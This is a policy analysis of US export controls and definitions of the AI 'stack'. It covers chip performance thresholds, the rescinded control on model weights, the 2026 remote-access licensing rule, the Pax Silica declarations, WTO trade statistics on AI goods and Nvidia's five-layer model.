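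Even with precise thresholds, an exporter cannot always classify a chip by itself, because a factory that makes a chip to someone else's design may not know how the finished product will perform. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the factory must presume that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a unless it can show otherwise, for example through a trusted designer. The November 2026 rule removed some of the ways to show this.

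Performance can also affect the bureau's decision on a licence. In January 2026, BIS (2026) moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the applicant must meet other conditions. The bureau named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that meet the technical limits. An American company still needs a licence to send either chip to China, but has some chance of getting one.

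### The control on model weights

In January 2025 the control list briefly gained an entry for part of what the export programme now calls Layer 3. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (100 trillion trillion). The entry did not cover published weights.

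That threshold is based on the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A developer who found a way to train an equally capable model with half the computation could fall below the threshold. Because the controls excluded published weights, a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign hospital, but not to publish them for everyone.

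The same rule required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. The United States and 18 allies could receive unlimited quantities, and the bureau would presumptively refuse exports to arms-embargoed countries. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s, and could receive up to twice that if it gave the United States security commitments. Even if each chip was only as powerful as an H100, the 100,000 chips for Qatar's national AI company would have used about twice the default allocation.

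Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026, the bureau issued a rule that formally removed 4E091 and the country tiers, and wrote in it that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

No entry on the control list now covers a model's weights as such, but people who help train models can still break the export rules. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), the bureau is concerned about models trained for companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. If such a model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, the bureau may put the foreign company that trained it on the Entity List, which restricts what exporters can supply to it. The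 controls can also apply to Americans who support the training, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025).

There was a reasonable case for controlling weights directly, because a finished model is the result of months of computing on expensive chips, and someone can copy it abroad much faster than they could ship a server. But a licence can't bring back a leaked copy, and chips are much easier to count. Dropping the control also removed a conflict with the export programme, which encourages companies to install American models in foreign data centres.

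### Renting chips in another country

For years, the two export agencies in the Commerce Department could have given different answers on whether renting out a computer was an export. The International Trade Administration included cloud services in Layer 1. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer received the computer's output, but not the computer, its software or the knowledge of how to make it.

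Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could apparently rent them in nearby countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access provides about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of its computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s.

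The November 2026 rule therefore requires a licence for chips and servers bound for a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the bureau's list of arms-embargoed countries. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The rule covers 3A090 chips other than separate high-bandwidth memory, 4A090 computers, the matching ".z" products, and related software and technology.

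The limit in H100s is a short calculation:

**12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) = 757.96**

A customer can use up to 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. ChinaTalk rounds this to 760, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100s or H200s. It would take fewer chips to reach the threshold if they were more powerful.

This is little computing power by model developers' standards. Divided by 16, the threshold is 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of that in practice, they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount in the old control on model weights. The limit is probably so low mainly because a company can rent from several data centres. It can also adapt or run an existing model with far less computing power than its developer needed to train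 it.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also calls the threshold low. Under the Diffusion Rule, companies could have exported more than twice that amount without a licence as a low-volume order. However, the old limit applied to the chips in an order, while the new one applies to the computing power available to restricted customers, so a data centre with 50,000 H100s and no such customers does not reach the new threshold.

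Operators must add up capacity across "linked" data centres, which share work and resources as a single system. Two linked sites with 700 H100s each would exceed the limit, but two unconnected ones apparently would not. Whether operators must also add up capacity across customers is less clear. National Law Review describes access by "a company", but WilmerHale describes the total that covered companies receive. Two Chinese customers with 500 H100s each would be below the limit on the first reading and above it on the second, so a careful operator would add them together.

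TPP also measures speed, so it does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. Read literally, the rule would cover a customer who rents 800 H100s for an afternoon but not one who rents 700 for a year, although the second customer does far more computing.

### Customers, intermediaries and changes of use

A data centre cannot avoid the rule by selling through another company. If a Singaporean developer rents the chips and trains a model for a company in Beijing, the computing can still fall under the rule, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as also covering models that a company trains through remote access and then supplies to restricted customers. The bureau can therefore still control some work on models indirectly, even though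 it has removed the entry for their weights.

The exporter must ask how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the bureau presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt. Jones Day notes that "knowledge" in the regulations also includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking.

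The obligation continues after delivery. If a foreign data centre starts with local customers and later gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP, its owner or operator must get a licence for the change, even if it played no part in importing the chips. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of controlled US content does not exempt a company that knows about the prohibited use.

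The rule contains no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies, but according to ChinaTalk, it does not currently cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company could therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule, while the same contract in Malaysia would require a licence. ChinaTalk expects the bureau to clarify this point.

One exemption depends on how the computing is used. No licence is needed if restricted companies use it only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. The bureau exempts these systems because, it says, they do not pose the same security threat. The exporter must report the arrangement, and the system must have no other use.

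Suppose a Chinese online shop rents 5,000 H100s in Malaysia to decide which shoes to show each shopper. This rental can qualify for the exemption. If the shop also uses the chips to write shoe descriptions, the rental no longer qualifies, because the exemption excludes systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. No measurement of the chips would reveal the difference, so the operator would have to know how its customer uses them, and some customers will not want to share that.

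The bureau's authority over rented computing is disputable. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to restrict remote access that Congress has not passed. The bureau also argues that its older rules already required a licence in some cases, such as when a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements "contestable". An operator who relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014 can fairly object to the claim that some of these contracts were already illegal, but that objection is much weaker for contracts signed after the new rule.

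### Five more countries

A listed chip needs a licence for some destinations but not others. An American company normally doesn't need one to send H100s to a hospital in Japan, unless the hospital has a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. This rule about parent companies applies worldwide, as the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in May 2026 guidance (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, 2026).

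The November rule restores the earlier list of countries to which chip exports need a licence, including much of the Middle East, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau believes that chips sent to these five are more likely to end up with a prohibited user. The requirement has no minimum amount of computing power, so it applies even to a single listed chip. The bureau will review applications case by case and consider how well each country enforces its own export controls.

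A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States is exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier sends the bureau monthly reports. The reports must identify each product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the parties involved. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which must wait for a licence to receive the same machines.

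### What appears on each list

The following table compares the five layers with controls aimed at advanced computing. Controls on particular customers and harmful uses can still apply to every layer.

| Item | Export programme | Advanced-computing controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced accelerators and their servers | Layer 1 | 3A090 and 4A090 | Promoted and controlled |
| Cloud access to these chips abroad | Layer 1 | Licence above 12 million TPP for restricted companies | Promoted, and controlled for some customers |
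| Cooling systems | Probably Layer 1 | No separate entry for AI cooling | Promoted only |
| Data pipelines and labelling | Layer 2 | No separate entry | Promoted only |
| Model weights | Layer 3 | No entry since November 2026 | Promoted only |
| Security software and applications | Layers 4 and 5 | No general entry; separate rules for encryption and military products | Mostly promoted only |
| Machines for making advanced chips | Outside the layers | Controls on listed machines and certain factories | Controlled only |
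| High-bandwidth memory sold separately | Uncertain | 3A090.c | Controlled, but perhaps also promoted as a chip |
| Ordinary grid transformers | Optional information | No AI entry | Neither |

The controls focus mainly on the bottom of the stack and the factories that supply it. In December 2024, for example, BIS added controls on certain chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory. A few expensive machines from known suppliers are easier to control than software that people can copy.

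The two lists also differ in how they cover Chinese connections. There are 22 arms-embargoed countries, but law firms count at most six countries of concern in the export programme. A company headquartered in a country only on the longer list could therefore supply part of a package, even though it would be a restricted customer for advanced chips.

The tests for ownership differ too. Suppose Chinese investors own 60 per cent of a company headquartered in Singapore with no parent company. It cannot join a consortium, because the programme bans majority Chinese ownership. But it might not count as Chinese under the export rule, since most descriptions of the rule refer to headquarters and ultimate parents. Jones Day describes the restriction more broadly, to include companies that people in the restricted countries own or control. The narrower reading is probably correct, because the bureau's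 summary uses the headquarters test and lists ownership among the things suppliers must investigate.

### Why a designated package may still need a licence

Even after designation, whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the product, destination, recipient and use. A pre-set consortium without a buyer cannot yet give the bureau all of these facts. Priority review may later shorten the wait for a licence.

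Suppose a designated consortium sells 5,000 H100s for a data centre in Jakarta. Whether the deal needs a licence, and under which of two rules, depends on who receives the chips and who rents them.

| Arrangement in Jakarta (invented) | Five-country rule | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| An Indonesian ministry buys the chips for its hospitals | Licence | No licence |
| An American cloud company buys them and serves only Indonesian customers | Monthly reports | No licence |
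| The American company rents 700 to one Chinese company for a chatbot | Monthly reports | No licence: 11.1 million TPP |
| The American company rents 1,000 to it for a chatbot | Monthly reports | Licence: 15.8 million TPP |
| The American company rents it 1,000 only to recommend products | Monthly reports | No licence, but a report on the exemption |

The hospital's model, data pipeline and record-search program are not in the table because none of them has its own entry in the AI controls. Their usefulness still depends on the hardware licence. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes access to competitive chips as critical to a foreign data centre's prospects. A consortium could have all its software ready and still be unable to install the package until the bureau approves the servers.

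The rules may also affect the ministry's budget. If it planned to pay for the data centre by renting spare chips to foreign companies, it would have to check who owns those companies and what they use the chips for. The consortium should explain this before the ministry signs the loan.

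## How other governments, trade bodies and companies define the stack

The Commerce Department uses one list to promote exports of the AI stack and another to control exports of some of its parts. The State Department has its own list, which goes much further back in the supply chain, to the refineries that process minerals for chips.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of governments that want to make the supply chains behind AI more secure. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF (2026).

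The *Pax Silica Declaration* encourages members to cooperate on "strategic stacks of the global technology supply chain". It names eight: software applications and platforms, frontier foundation models (the most advanced general-purpose models), connectivity and networks, compute and semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, transport logistics, minerals refining and processing, and energy. The applications, models, networks and chips would fit into the five American layers, but manufacturing, logistics and minerals would not. The export programme treats information about energy as optional.

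However, the list omits some items in the Commerce Department's version, namely data pipelines and labelling, and security products. It is also narrower on models, because it names frontier models, while Commerce's Layer 3 could include a small program that identifies crop diseases. The words "including, but not limited to" leave room for all of these, so the omissions show what the drafters had in mind more than what they meant to exclude.

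Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the initiative, listed the layers a little differently at a CSIS event, as energy, minerals, components, machinery, manufacturing, data centres, models and apps. "Machinery" presumably includes the chipmaking machines that SEMI wanted the Commerce Department to recognise. He did not mention networks or logistics. Such differences would matter to companies in a programme that awarded designations, but here no company qualifies for anything just because the declaration lists its product.

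In November 2026, ten of the participants signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. The declaration defines two things the signatories want to protect.

**Sensitive technologies** include goods, software, materials and knowledge, the components and inputs used to produce them, and their "means of production". To qualify, a technology must be essential to AI supply chains. It must also be one whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors would offer a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or whose misuse would pose significant security risks.

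**Critical infrastructure** means the physical and digital systems that those supply chains rely on. Examples include ports, terminals, transport and communications networks, the energy and computer systems these depend on, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. A system counts only if its disruption or hostile control could cause significant harm.

An etching machine in a Taiwanese chip factory falls outside the five layers, but it can be a sensitive technology under the San Francisco Declaration because it is a means of producing something essential. The declaration doesn't cover every input in the supply chain. The quartz in a chip, for example, counts only if losing control of it would do enough harm.

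Nobody can apply the definition without first estimating the harm. It has no thresholds or product codes, and an exporter could not use it to decide whether a particular pump is sensitive. The signatories propose five working groups, and the one on supply-chain cooperation "across the SI stack" might produce a more precise definition. They also added a footnote explaining that for some participants "super intelligence" refers to artificial intelligence.

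### What the State Department offers

On 12 August 2026 the State Department announced the Pax Silica AI Assistance Project, which would pay for a system to check the origin of shipments and move approved ones through customs faster. The department described the goods as "semiconductors, AI infrastructure, critical minerals, and related products", according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The system would start with Panama's ports and customs bodies and might later expand to other partner countries.

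This list is much shorter than the founding declaration's because the project deals with cargo. Models and applications do not pass through a port, and energy mostly travels by wire, pipeline or tanker. A transformer for a data centre might qualify as AI infrastructure, but the announcement does not define the term. The system's operators will need a firmer rule to decide which containers get the faster treatment.

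The project's budget is uncertain. The department said it was seeking to commit up to $50 million, but the public grant listing showed estimated funding of $0, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Applications closed on 20 August, eight days after the announcement, and by 17 November Bureaucracy Times had not been able to verify an award. It also reports a separate March plan to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for critical minerals, manufacturing assets and semiconductor supply chains. The plan was a statement of intent, and the department still had to work with Congress on the money.

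The department had also started a "concierge" service in February to help Pax Silica members buy American AI products. *State Department Launches AI Export 'Concierge' Pilot for Pax Silica Partners* (Edwards, 2026) lists power, cooling systems, software and hardware among these products. The service uses a network of about 270 diplomatic posts. A backup battery maker unsure whether it belongs in Layer 1 might therefore still get help from an American embassy if the buyer is in a member country.

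### Why the State Department's list is wider

Helberg gave the best explanation for the wider list in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. He divided the AI race into three contests: producing the best technology, winning market share, and securing the supply chains. The Commerce Department's export programme is mainly about market share, so its list can be limited to the equipment and software that a foreign ministry would buy and use. Pax Silica's list is wider because it is mainly about supply chains, and a shortage of refined minerals can stop American companies from making accelerators regardless of demand.

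The membership probably also influences how Pax Silica defines the stack. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes a group chosen largely for what each country can contribute. Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has critical minerals, and India has engineers and a growing capacity to process minerals. If the list covered only the five American layers, a mining country would have little role except as a buyer.

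A wide list is also easy for the State Department to adopt. Every item the Commerce Department adds to Layer 1 may enter the 51 per cent calculation and require disclosures about Chinese suppliers, but adding minerals to a declaration requires neither. The difficulty comes later, when officials have to divide a limited fund between refineries, factories and ports.

The Atlantic Council sees an advantage in putting all these stages under one initiative, because earlier US efforts dealt with them separately. A single initiative should help when one stage holds up another, for example if a chip factory has machines but cannot get a particular gas. That is not a reason for diplomats to sell all the stages together, because the gas supplier sells to factories and has no reason to meet a technology minister who wants a tutoring program.

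### Europe, India and China

Some European governments have accepted the Pax Silica list, but this does not give the European Union its own definition. Greece and Sweden joined individually. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, describes the EU as a guest and lists the Netherlands as a member. The Atlantic Council says the Netherlands attended the founding summit but chose not to sign, which fits the list of seven original signatories better.

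The Netherlands is home to ASML, the most important maker of lithography machines, which are an obvious example of a "means of production" under the San Francisco Declaration. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports but is not among the ten governments that agreed on that definition. The ten governments can therefore use the definition to label the machines as sensitive, but it gives them no control over the machines.

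India signed the San Francisco Declaration, as The Tribune reported in *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. It therefore endorsed an official description that extends from software and materials to ports and energy systems. That description concerns what governments should protect. India could accept all of it and still use a much shorter list to promote its own AI exports, as the United States does.

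China objects to the group itself. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. The newspaper is official, but the article is a commentary and does not give a Chinese definition of the stack. China's proposed controls on AI technologies, including chip design, are better evidence of which technologies Beijing wants to protect by keeping them at home, but they do not show what it would include in a package for foreign buyers.

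### What customs officers can count

The World Trade Organization (WTO) defines AI goods to measure trade in them. Its economists could not find out what every imported machine was for, so they chose product categories that customs authorities already record and added up the trade in those categories.

The categories come from the Harmonized System, an international set of six-digit codes for goods. Each pair of digits narrows the description. Code 85 covers electrical machinery, 8542 covers integrated circuits, and 8542.31 covers processors and controllers. The WTO's *AI-Enabling Products* (2025) lists the products with their codes from both the 2017 and 2022 editions, so that statisticians can match records from countries using either edition.

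The WTO's total for trade in AI-related goods includes semiconductors, servers, telecommunications equipment and about 100 other products, according to PYMNTS's *WTO Says AI-Related Goods Drove 43% of Global Trade Growth*. It also includes critical minerals. Trade in all these goods was worth $2.3 trillion in 2023, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on electronic commerce.

A product counts as "AI-enabling" if AI can use it, whether or not it does. Customs code 8542.31 can cover both a $30,000 accelerator and the cheap controller in a washing machine. The American export-control list would easily separate the two, because only the accelerator comes near its performance thresholds. Countries can add digits to the customs codes for their own purposes, but these additions differ, so an international total has to use the broad categories. That total almost certainly includes a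 good deal of ordinary electronics.

The value of trade in these goods rose by 16 per cent in 2024, 31 per cent in 2025 and 67 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to WTO figures quoted by Keaten (2026) in *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%*. The WTO's chief economist said the boom had surprised his team, who had expected growth to slow. By then the goods made up 14.8 per cent of all goods trade, roughly double their share between 2016 and 2023, according to The Business Times' *WTO lifts goods trade forecast on AI boom* (2026). They accounted for 47 per cent of the growth in value.

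That 14.8 per cent is not comparable with the figure from a year earlier. Associated Press' *WTO says AI-related buying binge and a spike in US imports* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the WTO's director-general put AI-related goods at 15 per cent of world trade. Comparing the two figures would suggest that the share barely changed, which is impossible if trade in these goods grew by 67 per cent and all other trade grew far more slowly.

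The newer figures are enough to work out what the earlier share would have been on the same basis. Let all goods trade in the first half of 2025 be 100, and the AI-enabling part of it be *x*. That part then grew by 0.67*x*. Since this was 47 per cent of all growth, total trade rose by 0.67*x* ÷ 0.47, or about 1.43*x*. The new share is therefore:

**1.67*x* ÷ (100 + 1.43*x*) = 14.8%**

On the 2026 basis, AI-enabling goods were about 10 per cent of trade in early 2025, not 15. The WTO probably used a shorter list of products in 2026 or calculated the total differently. A change in the list alone could therefore alter the apparent size of AI trade by half, which is a good reason to name the edition when quoting a total.

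The calculation also suggests that the value of all goods trade rose by about 14 per cent. Keaten reports growth of only 3.5 per cent for the same period, apparently measured by volume, so higher prices explain most of the difference. Some of the 67 per cent rise in AI-enabling goods may therefore reflect higher chip prices rather than more chips.

Trade totals can also count the same component more than once. In an invented example, South Korea exports $5,000 of memory to Taiwan, which builds it into an accelerator and exports that to Mexico for $30,000. Mexico installs the accelerator in a server and exports the server to the United States, with the accelerator making up $40,000 of the price. Customs records would then include $75,000 of trade for an accelerator that adds $40,000 to the final buyer's bill.

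### What the customs count misses

The WTO's 2025 World Trade Report names training data and cloud services among the AI inputs that most countries get through international markets, according to a summary by WITA, a Washington trade association. But customs authorities record only physical goods that cross a border, so they have no record of a hospital renting computers abroad or downloading a model.

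Trade statistics cover services separately. The WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) puts exports of commercial services at $9.56 trillion in 2025 and also tracks digitally delivered services. A foreign cloud contract should appear in these figures, but so do many services unrelated to AI. Open-weight models are even harder to count because their developers may give them away. If a hospital replaced an expensive American model with a free Chinese one, the trade figures would show only that it had stopped paying the American company.

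Trade totals can differ widely from what the export programme regards as American sales. Suppose an American cloud company equips a data centre in Jakarta with $250 million of servers made in Taiwan and earns $500 million from Indonesian customers over five years. Customs records list the servers as Indonesian imports from Taiwan. If the company sells through an Indonesian subsidiary, the $500 million may count largely as domestic sales in Indonesia. The export programme could regard the project as an American success even though almost none of it appears as an American export of goods or services.

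For investment, the WTO uses a different boundary. Its estimate of AI investment in North America includes software as well as computers and communications equipment, because national accounts record company spending on both. On that measure, AI accounted for around 70 per cent of investment growth in the first three quarters of 2025. The WTO warns that no single official measure exists and that inconsistent data make such estimates hard to compare.

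Investment figures also give more weight to data centre buildings than trade data do. The WTO cites research finding that imports make up 70 to 90 per cent of spending on computer equipment and recent AI investment, but less than 2 per cent of construction spending. Trade data therefore include almost none of the spending on constructing a data centre, yet data centres attracted more than a fifth of the world's foreign investment in newly built facilities in 2025.

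### Nvidia's cake and other company stacks

The best-known company definition comes from *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* by Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026). From bottom to top, his layers are energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. The American programme also has five layers, but their contents differ. Huang puts cooling, power delivery, land, construction and networking in infrastructure, gives energy its own layer, and has no layer for data or security.

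Huang puts energy at the base because he thinks it is what limits how much AI the world can run. The physical point is sound, and it also helps to sell chips. If a data centre cannot get more than 100 megawatts, its owner can double its output by buying accelerators that do twice as much work per watt. An owner with plenty of cheap electricity would have less reason to replace old accelerators.

Nvidia's own products are mainly in the chip and infrastructure layers, since it sells processors and the networking that connects them. TechRadar's *Nvidia wants to have your cake and eat it* speculates that the company could expand into the other layers. Nvidia already benefits from them because, as Huang writes, every successful application "pulls on every layer beneath it". For example, a new tutoring program needs more computing even if another company wrote it.

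The same reasoning extends to Chinese models. Huang praises DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese laboratory, for speeding up AI adoption and increasing demand for chips and energy. Dean Ball would count a Chinese model running on subsidised American chips as a strategic loss. Even if the two men agreed on which components AI needs, they would disagree about the sale, because Ball's purpose depends on a nationality condition that Huang's layers don't include.

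Business Today's *Jensen Huang Breaks Down AI* (2025) reports a talk in Washington in which Huang used the five layers to compare the United States with China. He said that America led in advanced chips and frontier models, while China had twice the energy capacity and dominated open-source AI. He also warned that China could soon export full AI stacks. This warning is a forecast, and Huang's company wants to keep selling abroad, so it is weak evidence of what China offers now.

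The layers and their order also change. In his 2026 keynote, Huang went "from land, power, and shell [the bare building] to infrastructure to chips" and then to platforms, models and applications, according to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026). Infrastructure had moved below chips, and platforms had become a separate layer. If each layer had its own suppliers and ownership rules, an export agency could not reorder the layers as casually as a speaker can.

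Companies tend to divide the stack most finely near their own business. Scale AI, which prepares data, listed all hardware as one item and data as another, whereas Nvidia separated chips from infrastructure and left data out. Self-interest is one explanation, but companies also know their own field in more detail, so a chip designer may see more layers in a server than a data-labelling company does.

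### The definitions side by side

The table places each definition against the five American layers. "Possible" means that a general term such as "software" could cover the layer.

| Definition and purpose | 1. Hardware | 2. Data | 3. Models | 4. Security | 5. Applications | Outside the five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pax Silica Declaration*: cooperation on supply | Chips, computing, networks | Not listed | Frontier models | Not a separate item | Yes | Manufacturing, logistics, minerals, energy |
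| San Francisco Declaration: protection | Yes | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Materials, means of production, ports, energy systems |
| Pax Silica AI Assistance Project: faster shipping | Chips, AI infrastructure | No | No | No | No | Critical minerals |
| WTO list: trade statistics | Chips, servers, telecoms equipment | No | No | No | No | Critical minerals |
| Nvidia: explaining its industry | Chips, infrastructure | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Energy, land, construction |
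| Scale AI: advice on the export programme | "Compute" | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes | None |

Every definition includes chips or the computers built from them, which are essential, expensive and easy to identify in both customs forms and sales material. The other layers vary with the purpose of the definition. Models and applications matter to anyone describing a working service, but not to a project that speeds up shipping, because they don't pass through ports. Minerals matter to governments worried about losing supplies and to statisticians tracking goods across borders, but would be of little use to a customer such as a hospital.

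The American programme is unusual in including data and security. A government worried about foreign control of its supplies may have less reason to include data labelling than minerals, because labelling work is easier to move to another country than mining. Other definitions tend to describe security as a quality the whole supply chain should have. The Commerce Department needs security to be a product because it is assembling an offer for buyers.

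A definition's purpose explains less about whether it includes power and cooling. The State Department's concierge service and the Commerce Department's export programme both try to sell American AI to foreign buyers, but only the concierge service clearly includes power equipment, probably because the two departments offer different things. An embassy can introduce a maker of electrical transformers to a ministry without calculating the US content of its products or making it join a consortium, so the embassy risks little by using a broad definition.
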